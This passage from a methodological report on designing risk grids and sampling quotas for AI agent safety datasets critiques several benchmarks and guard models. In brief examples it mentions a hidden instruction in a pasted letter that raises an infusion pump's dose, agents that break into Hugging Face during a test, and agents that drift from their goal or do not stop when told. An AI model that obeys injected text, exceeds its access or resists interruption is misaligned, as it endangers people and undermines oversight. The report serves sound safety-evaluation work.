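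*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents respond to changes in risk, separates reversibility from harm intensity. It splits severity into six mechanisms: harm intensity, scale, target susceptibility, system dependency, oversight and reversibility. Shang, Androna and colleagues change one mechanism in an existing trajectory and try to hold the others steady. To make a deletion irreversible, for instance, they replace a tool that moves files to a recoverable state with one that erases them. They explicitly don't claim that the mechanisms are statistically independent.

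Early audits found that changing one mechanism sometimes changed others, so the team tightened the definitions and had three language models review each edit. The models accepted 650 of 916 variations, counting edits meant to make risks harder to notice. Some rejected variations had other faults, such as an agent's reply that no longer fitted the new context.

One published example suggests that some overlap between the scales remains. In the original scenario, an agent is about to shut down a computer running a video editor. To make the affected data more sensitive, a revised version replaces the video editor with unsaved accounts and a database of patient records that is being moved. Other people presumably depend on that database, so the change probably increases system dependency too.

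### Deriving, restricting or merging axes

Developers can avoid contradictory cells by deriving severity from the other axes instead of drawing it. With Owiredu-Ashley's rule, a developer would draw the three properties and the program would assign the level, so all eight combinations would be consistent.

Deriving severity gives a developer less control over how scenarios are distributed across its levels. Because L5 covers four of the eight combinations, sampling the combinations equally would put half the scenarios at L5 and only an eighth at L2. Deriving an axis can also enlarge the grid. If a developer replaced severity in the example grid with the Council of Europe's scale and scope, each with five levels, the grid would grow from 2,000 cells to 10 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 10,000.

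The rule for combining factors into a severity rating also affects which cell a scenario belongs in. Under the definition in the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, an impact's scale, its scope or the difficulty of putting it right can each be enough to make it severe. A rule that averaged the three could rate a small but permanent harm as mild.

A developer can instead make the levels of one axis conditional on another. In experimental design, a strict form of this is called nesting. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) defines factors as crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other, and nested when each level of one belongs to a single level of the other. In *edibble*, software for planning experiments, Tanaka (2023) gives the example of a wheat trial with 18 plots at each of four sites.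 Crossing the 72 plots with the four sites would produce 288 pairs, 216 of which would place a plot at the wrong site.

A risk grid needs a looser version, because the same level of reversibility can appear under several levels of severity. Removing reversibility 1 from severity 5 leaves 24 of the 25 pairs, or 1,920 cells. If the developer defines severity 5 as strictly permanent harm, only reversibility 5 can go with it, which leaves 21 pairs and 1,680 cells. (A list of forbidden pairs, levels that cannot occur together, would have the same effect.)

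Conditional levels preserve more detail than a derived or merged scale, but a wrong condition removes valid cells without anyone noticing. In the Model Context Protocol standard, the "destructive" label applies only to tools that modify something. This rules out the odd combination of read-only and destructive, but a developer who relied on those two labels would have nowhere to record that a read-only tool leaks data.

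The simplest remedy is to merge severity and reversibility into one ordered scale. With five merged levels, the example grid shrinks to 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 cells. However, merging puts different harms at the same level. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a World Health Organization scale in which "moderate" harm can mean either an additional treatment or a permanent loss of function. A dataset could therefore include many moderate cases but none with a permanent loss of function.

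Merging the two scales also forces a developer to decide whether a large refundable loss is worse than a small permanent one. This is partly a moral question. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) compares ethical theories and finds that reversibility is highly important to utilitarians but a minor factor in rights-based ethics.

A merged scale can also hide what makes an agent fail. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. When they increased the number of people or things affected, only 14 of 78 did. On a single severity scale, both changes would have counted as higher risk.

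## Morphological analysis: ruling out combinations pair by pair

Any two axes can have levels that contradict each other, so a developer who wants to keep the axes separate needs a systematic way to find these contradictions. The oldest fully worked-out method is general morphological analysis. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it from the 1940s onwards. He used it to classify astronomical objects, develop jet and rocket engines, and study the law of space travel. Zwicky called the step that eliminates impossible combinations the "principle of contradiction and reduction" (Ritchey, 2002, *General Morphological Analysis*). Tom Ritchey, a Swedish researcher who has run more than 100 projects with the method, calls this step *cross-consistency assessment*.

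*Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) gives examples from some 80 published articles, ranging from engineering design to policy analysis. In this literature, axes are called parameters, levels are called values, and cells are called configurations.

### How a cross-consistency assessment works

If two levels cannot occur together, no cell that contains both of them can occur either. Reviewers can therefore judge pairs of levels instead of whole cells. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a procedure that comes down to four steps:

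1. List every pair of levels from different axes, and group the pairs by the two axes they come from.
2. For each group, ask whether the two axes constrain each other directly. If they don't, allow every pair in the group.
3. In the remaining groups, ask of each pair whether the two levels can coexist. Mark it with a hyphen (a good fit), a K (possible, but on the boundary) or an X (impossible).
4. Delete every cell that contains at least one X pair.

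Each new axis multiplies the number of cells, while the number of pairs grows only quadratically. Nine axes with four levels each produce 262,144 cells but 576 pairs.

It is easy to get Step 2 wrong by ruling out a pair because of an indirect connection. For example, a reviewer of agent risks might call "unreliable information, severity 5" impossible because unreliable information usually just makes a task fail, and a failed task is rarely a catastrophe. This argument depends on the harm type, so the connection is indirect. Forbidding the pair would also delete the fatal cases in which the unreliable information is a drug dose. Ritchey warns that beginners often overconstrain their models by looking for incompatibilities in every group.

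A level can also disappear altogether. Suppose a developer adds an axis for the kind of data an agent exposes, with the levels "medical", "financial" and "personal". A reviewer who judges physical harm only by an accident in which a robot arm injures someone and no data leaks might rule out all three. Every cell with physical harm would then be eliminated. Ritchey's software therefore requires at least one compatible level in every group. If there isn't one, the user has to add a level such as "not relevant", which here would be "no data exposed".

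### A grid for chemical accidents

One of Ritchey's published applications assessed how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. Its five axes, which include planning, training and equipment, have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 levels. That makes 768 cells and 144 pairs.

The working group rejected the combination of a full preparedness plan and basic education only. These two levels come from four-level axes, and the other three axes have 4, 3 and 4 levels, so the pair appears in 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 of the grid's 768 cells. Deleting those leaves 720. Ritchey doesn't state how many cells remained after all the judgements, but he reports that 1–10% usually survive, which would be about 8 to 77 cells here. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) puts the typical reduction at 90% or even 99%.

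A developer of safety data shouldn't expect, or aim for, such a large reduction. Most of these grids describe policies and organisations, and are meant partly to narrow down the options. Ritchey notes that models of the distant future often keep most of their cells because it is hard to rule out developments with confidence. Combinations of agent risks are also hard to rule out with confidence.

### The arithmetic on the example grid

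The example grid has 285 pairs to judge instead of 2,000 cells. A forbidden pair rules out one cell for each combination of levels on the other two axes, so the number of cells it rules out depends on which axes it comes from.

| Axes | Pairs to judge | Cells removed by one forbidden pair |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type and risk source | 80 | 25 |
| Harm type and severity | 50 | 40 |
| Harm type and reversibility | 50 | 40 |
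| Risk source and severity | 40 | 50 |
| Risk source and reversibility | 40 | 50 |
| Severity and reversibility | 25 | 80 |
| **Total** | **285** | |

If the developer adds the 14 failure modes as a fifth axis, the number of pairs rises only to 677.

A developer might define reversibility 1 as "no lasting change" and forbid it with every severity above the lowest, not just severity 5. Ruling out these four pairs removes 320 cells and leaves 1,680.

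Whether the stricter rule is correct depends on what "change" refers to. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's telephone system, and a technician restores it an hour later exactly as it was. The system has suffered no lasting change, but a patient who couldn't get through may have. If the reversibility axis describes only the system, the rule deletes a serious risk. If it describes everyone affected, the scenario belongs at a higher level on that axis, where the rule doesn't delete it.

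### Logical, empirical and normative objections

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. A *logical* contradiction follows from the meaning of the levels alone. For example, in a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, giving everyone the same shelter quality contradicted building shelters only in the largest cities. An *empirical* incompatibility depends on knowledge of the world. A project on disaster planning in Japan ruled out preventing earthquakes, although Ritchey adds that this is impossible only for now. A *normative* objection is a judgement that a combination is undesirable or bad practice.

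Only logical contradictions are safe to delete without evidence. Anyone can check them by reading the definitions, and no future event can make them possible unless the developer changes a definition. (Ritchey doesn't treat such contradictions as a sign of badly chosen axes. In policy work they can show where two parties' aims conflict.)

Empirical objections can be mistaken, and they can go out of date when an agent gets new tools. They need evidence, such as a list of the agent's tools and permissions, and a developer has to recheck them when that evidence changes.

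Normative objections don't belong in a risk grid, because safety data is mostly about things that ought not to happen. In the rescue-service project, fire chiefs and engineers rejected the combination of specialised equipment and inadequate training. They agreed that it was possible but considered it bad policy, and it turned out that this and similar mismatches had caused problems in the past. Crossing the combination out makes sense when designing a good rescue service, but someone writing accident scenarios should start with it. Ritchey keeps normative judgements out of the first round, so that a group establishes what is possible before it discusses what is desirable.

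### When every pair is possible but the triple isn't

Pairwise judgements miss contradictions that involve three levels. Suppose a developer defines severity 5 as "permanent loss, or the interruption of an essential public service across a whole city". Now consider *financial harm*, *severity 5* and *reversibility 1*:

- Financial harm can have severity 5, for instance if someone permanently loses their life savings.
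- Financial harm can have reversibility 1, for instance if a bank immediately cancels a mistaken payment.
- Severity 5 can go with reversibility 1. An agent might close the valves of a city's water supply, and an engineer might reopen them a few minutes later.

All three pairs are possible, but the triple is contradictory because an easily undone financial loss is neither permanent nor an interruption of a public service. The same is true of every other harm type except harm to public services.

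Forbidding a pair cannot solve this problem. If the developer allows severity 5 with reversibility 1, the grid keeps 72 contradictory cells, one for each combination of the nine other harm types and eight risk sources. Forbidding the pair removes those cells, but it also removes the eight valid ones about citywide interruptions, which are the kind of rare, dangerous case the data should include. The developer needs a rule that names harm type, severity and reversibility together.

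Judging all 1,250 combinations of three levels in the example grid would take so much work that a reviewer might almost as well go through the 2,000 cells. It is more practical to check triples only where a definition contains an "or", or where a pair is possible for just one or two levels of a third axis.

Many far-fetched cells also pass a pairwise check. In the earlier example of the calendar agent and the unanswered emergency calls, each pair of levels is plausible for some agent. The scenario becomes contrived only when all the levels have to fit a single calendar agent.

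### What happens to averages when implausible profiles go

Survey researchers, too, have long had to decide whether to exclude odd combinations. In a *conjoint experiment*, they show people pairs of invented profiles, such as two election candidates, and ask which they prefer. The researchers usually draw each attribute at random, which produces some odd profiles, such as a doctor without a college degree.

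*Which Effect of Race?* (2026) treats exclusion as a choice about weights. The researcher gives the excluded profiles a weight of zero and scales up the others until the weights sum to one. Any effect the researcher then measures is an average over the remaining profiles only. Giving a profile zero weight doesn't imply that it cannot occur.

Forbidding pairs in the example grid changes the balance of the data. If a developer forbids combining reversibility 1 with severities 2 to 5 and samples the remaining 1,680 cells equally, the share of scenarios with reversibility 1 falls from 20% to 4.8%, and the share with severity 1 rises from 20% to 23.8%. A developer who wanted equal shares would have to correct for this.

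Weights can change a study's conclusions. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of candidates for Congress. When all attribute levels were equally likely, being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate's support (−0.09 percentage points). When the researchers weighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. The near-zero average had come from the large number of unrealistic profiles.

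They also found that removing a few extreme profiles is not enough to correct such an estimate, because the remaining profiles can still have unrealistic weights. The weights matter most when attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Without interactions, the choice of profiles would not change the result.

A guard model's accuracy is an average of the same kind. If a model catches 90% of the risks in 1,600 ordinary cells and 40% in 400 odd ones, its average over the whole grid is 80%. If the developer deletes the odd cells, the average rises to 90%, although the model hasn't improved.

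Odd profiles don't seem to trouble respondents in these surveys much. In eye-tracking experiments, respondents looked at odd profiles and chose between them much as they did with ordinary ones, and the few differences were small and inconsistent. That is mildly reassuring for developers who keep strange scenarios, but it is weak evidence about how a language model learns from them. Respondents may be untroubled because they consider attributes one at a time instead of asking how they fit together. A guard model that read scenarios one attribute at a time wouldn't be confused by odd combinations, but it also wouldn't learn what makes a particular combination dangerous.

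### LPS-Bench: 570 cases from 585 combinations

Missing combinations in a published dataset can look like deliberate pruning. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents plan safely during long computer tasks. It combines 65 scenarios, such as booking tickets online, with nine types of risk. Full crossing would give 9 × 65 = 585 combinations, but the benchmark has 570 cases. The obvious guess is that the team removed 15 combinations that made no sense.

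The published results rule this out. The safety rates of the 13 models imply how many cases each risk type has. For example, all the rates for mistakes in the order of tasks are multiples of 1/55, which implies 55 cases. The same calculation gives 62 cases for over-compliance, 65 for hidden triggers in the environment, 52 for attacks that exploit timing gaps, and between 66 and 68 for each of the other five types.

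Five types therefore have more cases than there are scenarios, so some scenarios must appear more than once under the same type. If each case belongs to one scenario, the benchmark fills at most 559 of the 585 combinations and leaves at least 26 empty. The difference of 15 is the coincidental net result of repeated and empty combinations.

It is unclear why the gaps exist. Chen and colleagues don't describe any check for implausible combinations. Their reviewers verify that the simulated tools work, confirm that the safety criteria are accurate, and filter out scenarios that are too simple. Some combinations may have failed these checks, or the team may never have tried them.

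The benchmark's instructions for generating cases do contain another kind of restriction. Over-compliance means that an agent follows the literal wording of a request and ignores what the user obviously wanted. Under the template for this risk, the agent's incomplete plan should cause only economic loss and wasted time, and nothing unsafe. This works like a forbidden pair between over-compliance and physical harm. It excludes a case where a care-home manager asks an agent to cut the heating bill and the agent switches off the heating on a freezing night. Counting scenarios and risk types wouldn't expose the omission, because harm isn't one of the benchmark's axes.

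### How a few wrong judgements delete real risks

The main danger of the method is over-pruning, the deletion of coherent cells. Wrongly rejecting one pair removes between 25 and 80 cells of the example grid, and each cell is deleted if any of its six pairs is rejected. If reviewers wrongly reject a share *e* of the coherent pairs, independently of each other, a coherent cell survives with probability (1 − *e*)⁶. The grid loses about 6% of its coherent cells at an error rate of 1%, and 26% at an error rate of 5%. Adding a fifth axis raises the number of pairs per cell to ten and the loss at a 5% error rate to 40%.

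Rare, dangerous cells are probably the most likely to be lost this way, since reviewers tend to reject what they have never seen. Suppose a reviewer deletes 25 cells by rejecting the pair "direct prompt injection, physical and health harm" because it doesn't fit office assistants, the only agents they have in mind. But a nurse could paste a supplier's letter into a message to an agent that manages infusion pumps, and the letter could contain a hidden instruction to raise the maximum dose.

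Ruling out the combination of read-only tools and severe harm would be a similar mistake, because such tools can leak data. In July 2026, as the evaluator METR later described, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many reviewers might have called that outcome far-fetched beforehand.

Ritchey's guidance doesn't fully settle how to treat such cases. In his marking scheme, pairs that are "unlikely or far-fetched" get a K and stay in the grid. But his definition of empirical incompatibility includes relationships that reviewers consider highly improbable, which they may reject. For agent risks, the difference between "unlikely" and "highly improbable" is often only a reviewer's impression. Ritchey also advises reviewers to stay open to combinations that at first seem "impossible or implausible (or just plain weird)". A cautious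 developer would use X only for logical contradictions and verified physical or technical limits, and mark everything else K.

Requiring two reviewers to agree on each deletion also helps. If each wrongly rejects 5% of valid pairs and their mistakes are independent, both will reject only 0.25% of them, and the grid will lose about 1.5% of its valid cells instead of 26%. Colleagues share assumptions, so in practice the benefit will be smaller. Ritchey has given the same grid to different groups and brought them together to discuss where their judgements differed. This is more useful if the groups have different backgrounds, since a hospital engineer would have recognised the infusion pump problem.

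### Recording, down-weighting and reopening deletions

Ritchey insists that a group write down its reasons during the assessment, because people soon forget or confuse them. For a risk grid, the record should also include what would make the developer reconsider. Three entries might look like this:

| Pair | Objection | Decision | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 5, reversibility 1 | Logical: severity 5 means permanent harm | Delete 80 cells | The definition of either level changes |
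| Direct prompt injection, physical harm | Empirical: the agent controls no equipment | Keep 25 cells at a lower weight | The agent gets access to a device, or someone describes a route to harm without one |
| Malicious user instruction, psychological harm | Normative: the team finds stalking scenarios distasteful | Keep 25 cells at full weight | – |

The second entry is an example of *down-weighting*, which makes doubtful cells rarer without removing them. Suppose the developer deletes the 80 contradictory cells, has doubts about 300 of the other 1,920, and makes each doubtful cell a tenth as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one. In 10,000 draws, the doubtful cells together receive about 180 scenarios, compared with about 1,560 if all 1,920 cells were equally likely. Each doubtful cell still has a 45% chance of appearing at least once.

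This wastes little effort on strange stories, but a 45% chance is poor for a catastrophic cell. De la Cuesta and colleagues weight profiles by how often they occur because they want an average that holds for real elections. A safety developer who used frequency alone would lose most of the rare dangerous cells. It would be better to lower the weight of doubtful cells only when their severity is low, and to keep doubtful cells of severity 4 or 5 at full weight until someone has seriously tried to write a scenario for them.

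Developers can check past deletions against real incidents. When an agent causes harm, the developer can assign the incident a level on each axis and have a program compare its six pairs with the list of forbidden pairs. A match means that the rejected combination has happened, or that whoever labelled the incident understood a definition differently from whoever wrote the rule. One confirmed incident is enough to overturn an empirical objection, but the absence of incidents is much weaker evidence in its favour, especially for tools that few people use yet.

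### Language models as judges of plausibility

A developer with several large grids might use a language model to judge the pairs, but the evidence that models can do this well is indirect. As described earlier, raw sentence probabilities are a poor guide, at least in older base models, although they may understate what models have learned.

Models can be reliable judges when they have a clear standard. In LPS-Bench, the model DeepSeek-R1 assessed whether agents had behaved safely, using a written safety criterion for each case and a complete record of what the agent had done. Two people independently checked 216 of the trajectories and agreed on 210, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict on 202 of those. A model judging whether a combination is plausible has neither such a criterion nor such a record, and if nobody has seen the combination before, there is no known correct answer to check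 its judgment against.

Asking a model for an example is therefore safer than asking it for a score. A pair is possible if even one coherent scenario contains it, so the model needs to write only one convincing scenario, which a person can check step by step. If the model fails to write one, the pair may still be possible. Ritchey likewise expects human groups to have an example ready when someone doubts that a combination they allowed is possible.

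A developer can also test a model judge on real incidents that happened after its training data ends. The developer would describe each incident only by its levels and mix the incidents with pairs that are contradictory by definition. The share of real incidents that the judge rejects estimates the share of real risks it would delete.

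## AgentDoG 1.5 and ForesightSafety-SAGE: quotas for categories and combinations

After deleting impossible combinations, developers still have to decide how many scenarios each remaining cell should get. If they leave this to chance, they will get very few scenarios of the kinds the generator rarely produces. The usual remedy is *stratified sampling*, which divides the cells into groups called *strata* and gives each group a quota. A stratum can be as broad as a whole harm type or as narrow as a single cell.

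### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Suppose a hospital wants to test an agent on 200 tasks. Letters about appointments make up 99% of the agent's work, and a mistake in one is a nuisance. The other 1% is changes to medication orders, where a mistake can kill. The agent gets 10% of the letters and 20% of the orders wrong, but the hospital doesn't know this. If the hospital draws the 200 tasks at random from the agent's work, there is a 13% chance that none of them will be a medication order.

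Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing the number of tasks from each stratum beforehand. *Equal allocation* gives every stratum the same number, and *proportional allocation* gives each stratum its share of the population. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes into account how much the outcomes vary within a stratum:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ ÷ (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …)

Here n is the total sample, nₕ the number of tasks drawn from stratum h, Wₕ that stratum's share of the population, and Sₕ the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 for the letters and 0.4 for the orders. The medication orders therefore get 200 × 0.004 ÷ 0.301, or about 3 tasks.

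| Allocation | Letters | Medication orders | Standard error, overall failure rate | Standard error, failure rate on orders | Chance of seeing at least one failed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 198 | 2 | 2.1 points | 28 points | 36% |
| Neyman | 197 | 3 | 2.1 points | 23 points | 49% |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 3.0 points | 4 points | nearly 100% |

For a given number of tasks, Neyman allocation estimates the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, but it assigns almost no tasks to the medication orders. Equal allocation makes the overall estimate about 40% less precise, but it is the only one of the three that gives much information about the orders. The choice depends on whether the hospital wants to estimate an average or to include enough examples from the rare stratum to be useful. Safety datasets are usually built for the second purpose, because a model can't learn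 from examples that aren't in the data.

The allocation changes if the hospital estimates average harm instead of the average failure rate. If a wrong order does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong letter, the standard deviation of harm on the orders is also 1,000 times larger, and Neyman allocation gives them 186 of the 200 tasks. At a ratio of 100 they get 115, so the allocation depends heavily on a harm ratio that nobody knows precisely.

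Neyman allocation also needs the standard deviations in advance. If the hospital tries ten orders in a pilot and the agent gets them all right, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns no further tasks to orders. With a true failure rate of 20%, this happens in 11% of pilots. A minimum quota for each stratum ensures that orders are still tested.

### Reweighting after oversampling

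Equal allocation distorts the raw average. With 100 tasks in each stratum, the hospital would expect to see 10 failed letters and 20 failed orders, a raw failure rate of 15%. The true rate is 10.1%. To correct this, the hospital gives each task a weight equal to its stratum's share of real work divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 for a letter and 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 for an order, and the weighted rate is

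(1.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 20) ÷ 200 = 10.1%

The correction costs precision. The 200 tasks now estimate the overall rate about as well as 100 tasks drawn in proportion.

These weights are for evaluation. Applying them to the training examples too would make each letter count 99 times as much as each medication order, which would undo the oversampling. Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs in actual use. A hospital can count its medication orders, but the developer of a synthetic dataset rarely knows how often corrupted tool feedback causes financial harm.

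### Soft balancing in AgentDoG 1.5

*AgentDoG 1.5*, the Shanghai team's second guard-model project, was published in May 2026 and applies quotas loosely. It extends the original taxonomy to two specific systems: OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works across applications, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The 15 new categories include contaminated memory, instructions hidden in a code repository, and messages sent to the wrong channel. They expand the grid from 1,120 cells to 3,465 (15 risk sources × 21 failure modes × 11 harms).

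Of the new cells, 220 are doubtful because they pair a risk source introduced for one system with a failure mode introduced for the other. For example, a scenario might require an instruction hidden in a code repository to make the agent send a message to the wrong chat channel. That is possible for an agent that both writes code and sends messages, so a developer shouldn't delete all 220 cells. The taxonomy's notes also describe several OpenClaw failures, such as acting beyond the scope of a request, as relevant to Codex.

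The pipeline still draws each axis independently and filters the finished trajectories, but the team now also counts combinations of labels. The team then applies *soft balancing*, thinning out overrepresented categories where necessary and keeping rare cases if the trajectory clearly supports their labels. It doesn't force equal numbers, since that could mean keeping poor scenarios to fill a quota.

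Suppose four cells contain 400, 60, 5 and 0 scenarios, and the developer caps each cell at 50. The counts become 50, 50, 5 and 0. Thinning the two largest cells raises the third cell's share from 1% to 5%, but the fourth is still empty, because only generating more scenarios can fill it.

Thinning scenarios by category can also remove rare combinations. Suppose 1,000 scenarios involve indirect prompt injection and only six of those end in physical harm. If the developer keeps a random 200, there is a 26% chance that all six are lost. A developer who counts scenarios by combination can spot these six and exempt them. *AgentDoG 1.5* has a rule for keeping rare cases that would protect such combinations, but it doesn't give thresholds for "rare" or "overrepresented", or counts by combination. It reports that the pool covers all 15 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, but not which combinations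 of them the pool includes.

### Selecting about 1,000 training examples

After balancing, the team cuts the pool to roughly 1,000 examples. With one label per axis, these can cover at most about 1,000 of the 3,465 cells, or 29%. Random selection would cover 25% on average if all cells were equally common, but the team instead keeps the examples with the highest *influence scores*.

*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring method. It starts from a small set of target prompts, each with two responses. In the guard-model version, one response correctly identifies the risk in a trajectory and the other misses or downplays it. For each pair, the method calculates the change to the model's parameters that would make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely. It then averages these changes into a single direction. A training example scores highly if learning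 from it would push the parameters in that direction.

The method weights each pair in the average by the probability the model already assigns to the good response relative to the bad one, adjusted for length. A familiar risk might have a weight of 0.6 and an unfamiliar one 0.1. The method does this because a small training budget should achieve more on behaviour the model has nearly learned.

This weighting is a disadvantage for rare dangerous cells. If the familiar and the unfamiliar pair pull the parameters in unrelated directions with equal strength, a training example that matches only the familiar pair scores six times as high as one that matches only the unfamiliar pair. If the target prompts don't include the rare risk at all, the score doesn't favour examples of it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may neglect behaviour missing from the target prompts, and that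 poorly specified targets can exclude useful minority patterns. They recommend that people review what the method removes.

The score doesn't measure redundancy either, because the method computes it separately for each example. Two near-copies of a common scenario get nearly the same score, so selection can keep both and drop the only example of a rare cell. A rare example can survive if it teaches something general, such as checking a tool's output before acting on it. But selection comes after soft balancing, so it can remove cases that balancing kept. *AgentDoG 1.5* doesn't report how the final 1,000 examples are distributed over the grid.

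In ordinary instruction training, selecting the top-scoring examples can favour some tasks over others. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that influence scores were much larger for some tasks than for others. When they used an established method to pick 10% of a dataset, it favoured examples with high influence on a general-knowledge test. The trained model did no better on that test than one trained on a random 10% (64.7% against 64.9%), and it did worse on a reasoning test (62.0% against 65.0%).

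To fix this, they put the scores for different target examples on a common scale, then repeatedly added the training example that most improved the worst-served target. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, compared with 44.9% for random selection. The differences are modest, and the tasks were unrelated to agent safety. The method also protects only what the target examples represent, so a developer would still need one for each rare risk.

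Another option is to select for variety. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a method for choosing pairs of better and worse answers, selects pairs that push a model in different directions instead of ranking each pair separately. Training on 11.6% of the pairs gave results competitive with training on all of them across six safety benchmarks. But differences in how pairs affect a model may not correspond to the cells of a risk grid. The simplest safeguard is to rank examples within each stratum, so that rare scenarios are compared only with others of their kind.

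### Higher accuracy with more missed dangers

Selection doesn't seem to harm average performance. Lin and colleagues tested their method on a private pool of about 2,000 safety examples and measured the results on ATBench. Every subset they tried produced a higher F1 score than the full pool, and the best subset contained only 40% of the examples. F1 combines the share of unsafe trajectories a model catches with the share of the trajectories it flags that are unsafe. Like overall accuracy, it can rise even if a model gets worse on a few rare cells.

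*AgentDoG 1.5* reports clear gains over the first version. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter models from both versions on ATBench, along with 4B-U, a variant of the new model trained to judge safety and diagnose the risk together. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe trajectories caught | Unsafe trajectories missed, of 497 | False alarms, of 503 safe trajectories |
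|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.0 | 64.0% | 88.9% | about 55 | about 305 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 72.4% | 80.3% | about 98 | about 178 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B-U | 78.4% | 75.7% | about 121 | about 95 |

The higher accuracy comes entirely from fewer false alarms. The new model misses nearly twice as many unsafe trajectories as the old one, and the most accurate variant misses even more. This may be a good trade, because people stop using a guard that flags 60% of safe runs, but not if the additional misses are catastrophic. The published results don't show how severe those misses are or which cells they belong to.

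The new model is much better than its predecessor at naming the kind of risk. In unsafe trajectories, it identified the risk source 75.2% of the time (up from 46.8%), the failure mode 27.5% (up from 16.5%) and the harm 62.9% (up from 40.6%). After further training on the Codex and OpenClaw formats, it also judged 80.0% of trajectories correctly on the Codex version of ATBench and 84.0% on the OpenClaw version.

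None of these results isolates the effect of balancing. Between the two versions, the team also changed the underlying model, added written reasoning by GPT-5.4 to the training examples, introduced influence-based selection and used reinforcement learning for the diagnosis task. A direct test would train the same model separately on 1,000 random examples, 1,000 balanced examples and 1,000 examples that were balanced and then selected, and compare the misses for each combination. The closest published comparison tests filtering. When the team trained agents rather than guards on safety data that AgentDoG 1.5 had checked, the agents' harm score on a separate benchmark was 20.3%, compared with 31.9% for unchecked data.

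### Equal quotas in ForesightSafety-SAGE

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,072 test scenarios for agents, uses quotas more strictly. It divides risks into 16 subcategories, such as "objective drift" (the agent gradually replaces its original goal) and "interruption failure" (it doesn't stop when told to). Each subcategory belongs to exactly one of five broader headings, so the 16 subcategories form a single axis and the headings don't multiply the number of cells.

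For each subcategory, the team wrote a specification covering how the agent fails, what it may and may not do, which tools it has and what pressure the user applies. Experts then wrote seven full scenarios as examples. GPT-5.4 generated 100 more, of which the team kept 60 after automatic scoring and checks. Each of the 16 subcategories therefore has 67 scenarios, and 960 scenarios in total (60 × 16) were generated automatically.

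The method is equal allocation with the subcategories as strata. Because the target was 60 out of 100 for every subcategory, the acceptance rate doesn't show which subcategories were hard to fill. A difficult subcategory could include weaker scenarios than an easy one, as long as they met the minimum standard.

To check quality, two annotators with backgrounds in AI each rated ten automatically generated scenarios from every subcategory, 160 in total, on a scale from 1 to 5:

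| What they rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Whether the risk label fitted the scenario | 4.28 |
| Realism of the role, task, pressure and consequences | 4.31 |
| Design of the tools | 4.73 |

A scenario passed if all three of an annotator's ratings were at least 3. This happened in 307 of 320 judgments (95.9%), and the annotators agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%). They noted specific problems in 13 scenarios. The most common were an unclear role or task and a risk label that didn't match the scenario. Tools that didn't suit the task and implausible pressure or consequences were less common.

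The audit suggests that glaring faults are uncommon, but the annotators' agreement doesn't show that they could reliably recognise incoherent scenarios. There were 13 failing verdicts and 13 scenarios on which the annotators disagreed, so they never failed the same scenario. Two people who each failed about 4% of scenarios at random would also agree about 92% of the time. Each annotator spent two hours on the task, or about 45 seconds per scenario.

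The sample wasn't random either. Jia and colleagues took the first ten scenarios left in each subcategory after filtering. If the best-scoring scenarios came first, the other 50 may be worse. Ten is also a small sample for judging a single subcategory. Even if all ten are sound, as many as 26% of the subcategory's scenarios could plausibly be faulty.

The main result is that the 12 tested agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average, but because of the equal quotas, this average gives all 16 subcategories the same weight. According to one of the four models that judged the runs, the rate was 12.3% for interruption failure and 85.0% for leaving an inadequate audit trail. In a workplace where nine out of ten risky situations were of the first kind and one was of the second, the average would be about 20%, and with the proportions reversed, it would be about 78%.

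### Combinations inside a subcategory

The quota guarantees 67 scenarios about objective drift, for instance, but doesn't control what harm they involve. In one published example, a shopping assistant asked for cheap headsets ends up recommending an expensive brand. A more dangerous case would be an agent that has to keep a vaccine refrigerator cold but, under pressure about energy bills, gradually shifts to saving electricity. The quota would be met even if all 67 scenarios were as mild as the headset example.

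Jia and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the selected scenarios to cover the main ways of failing, limiting how many come from the same field of work, and removing scenarios that are too similar. For interruption failure, the specification lists settings such as medication dispensing and construction equipment, so some scenarios are likely to involve physical danger. These measures encourage variety, but none sets a quota for severity or for combinations of subcategory and harm.

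### How narrow a stratum has to be

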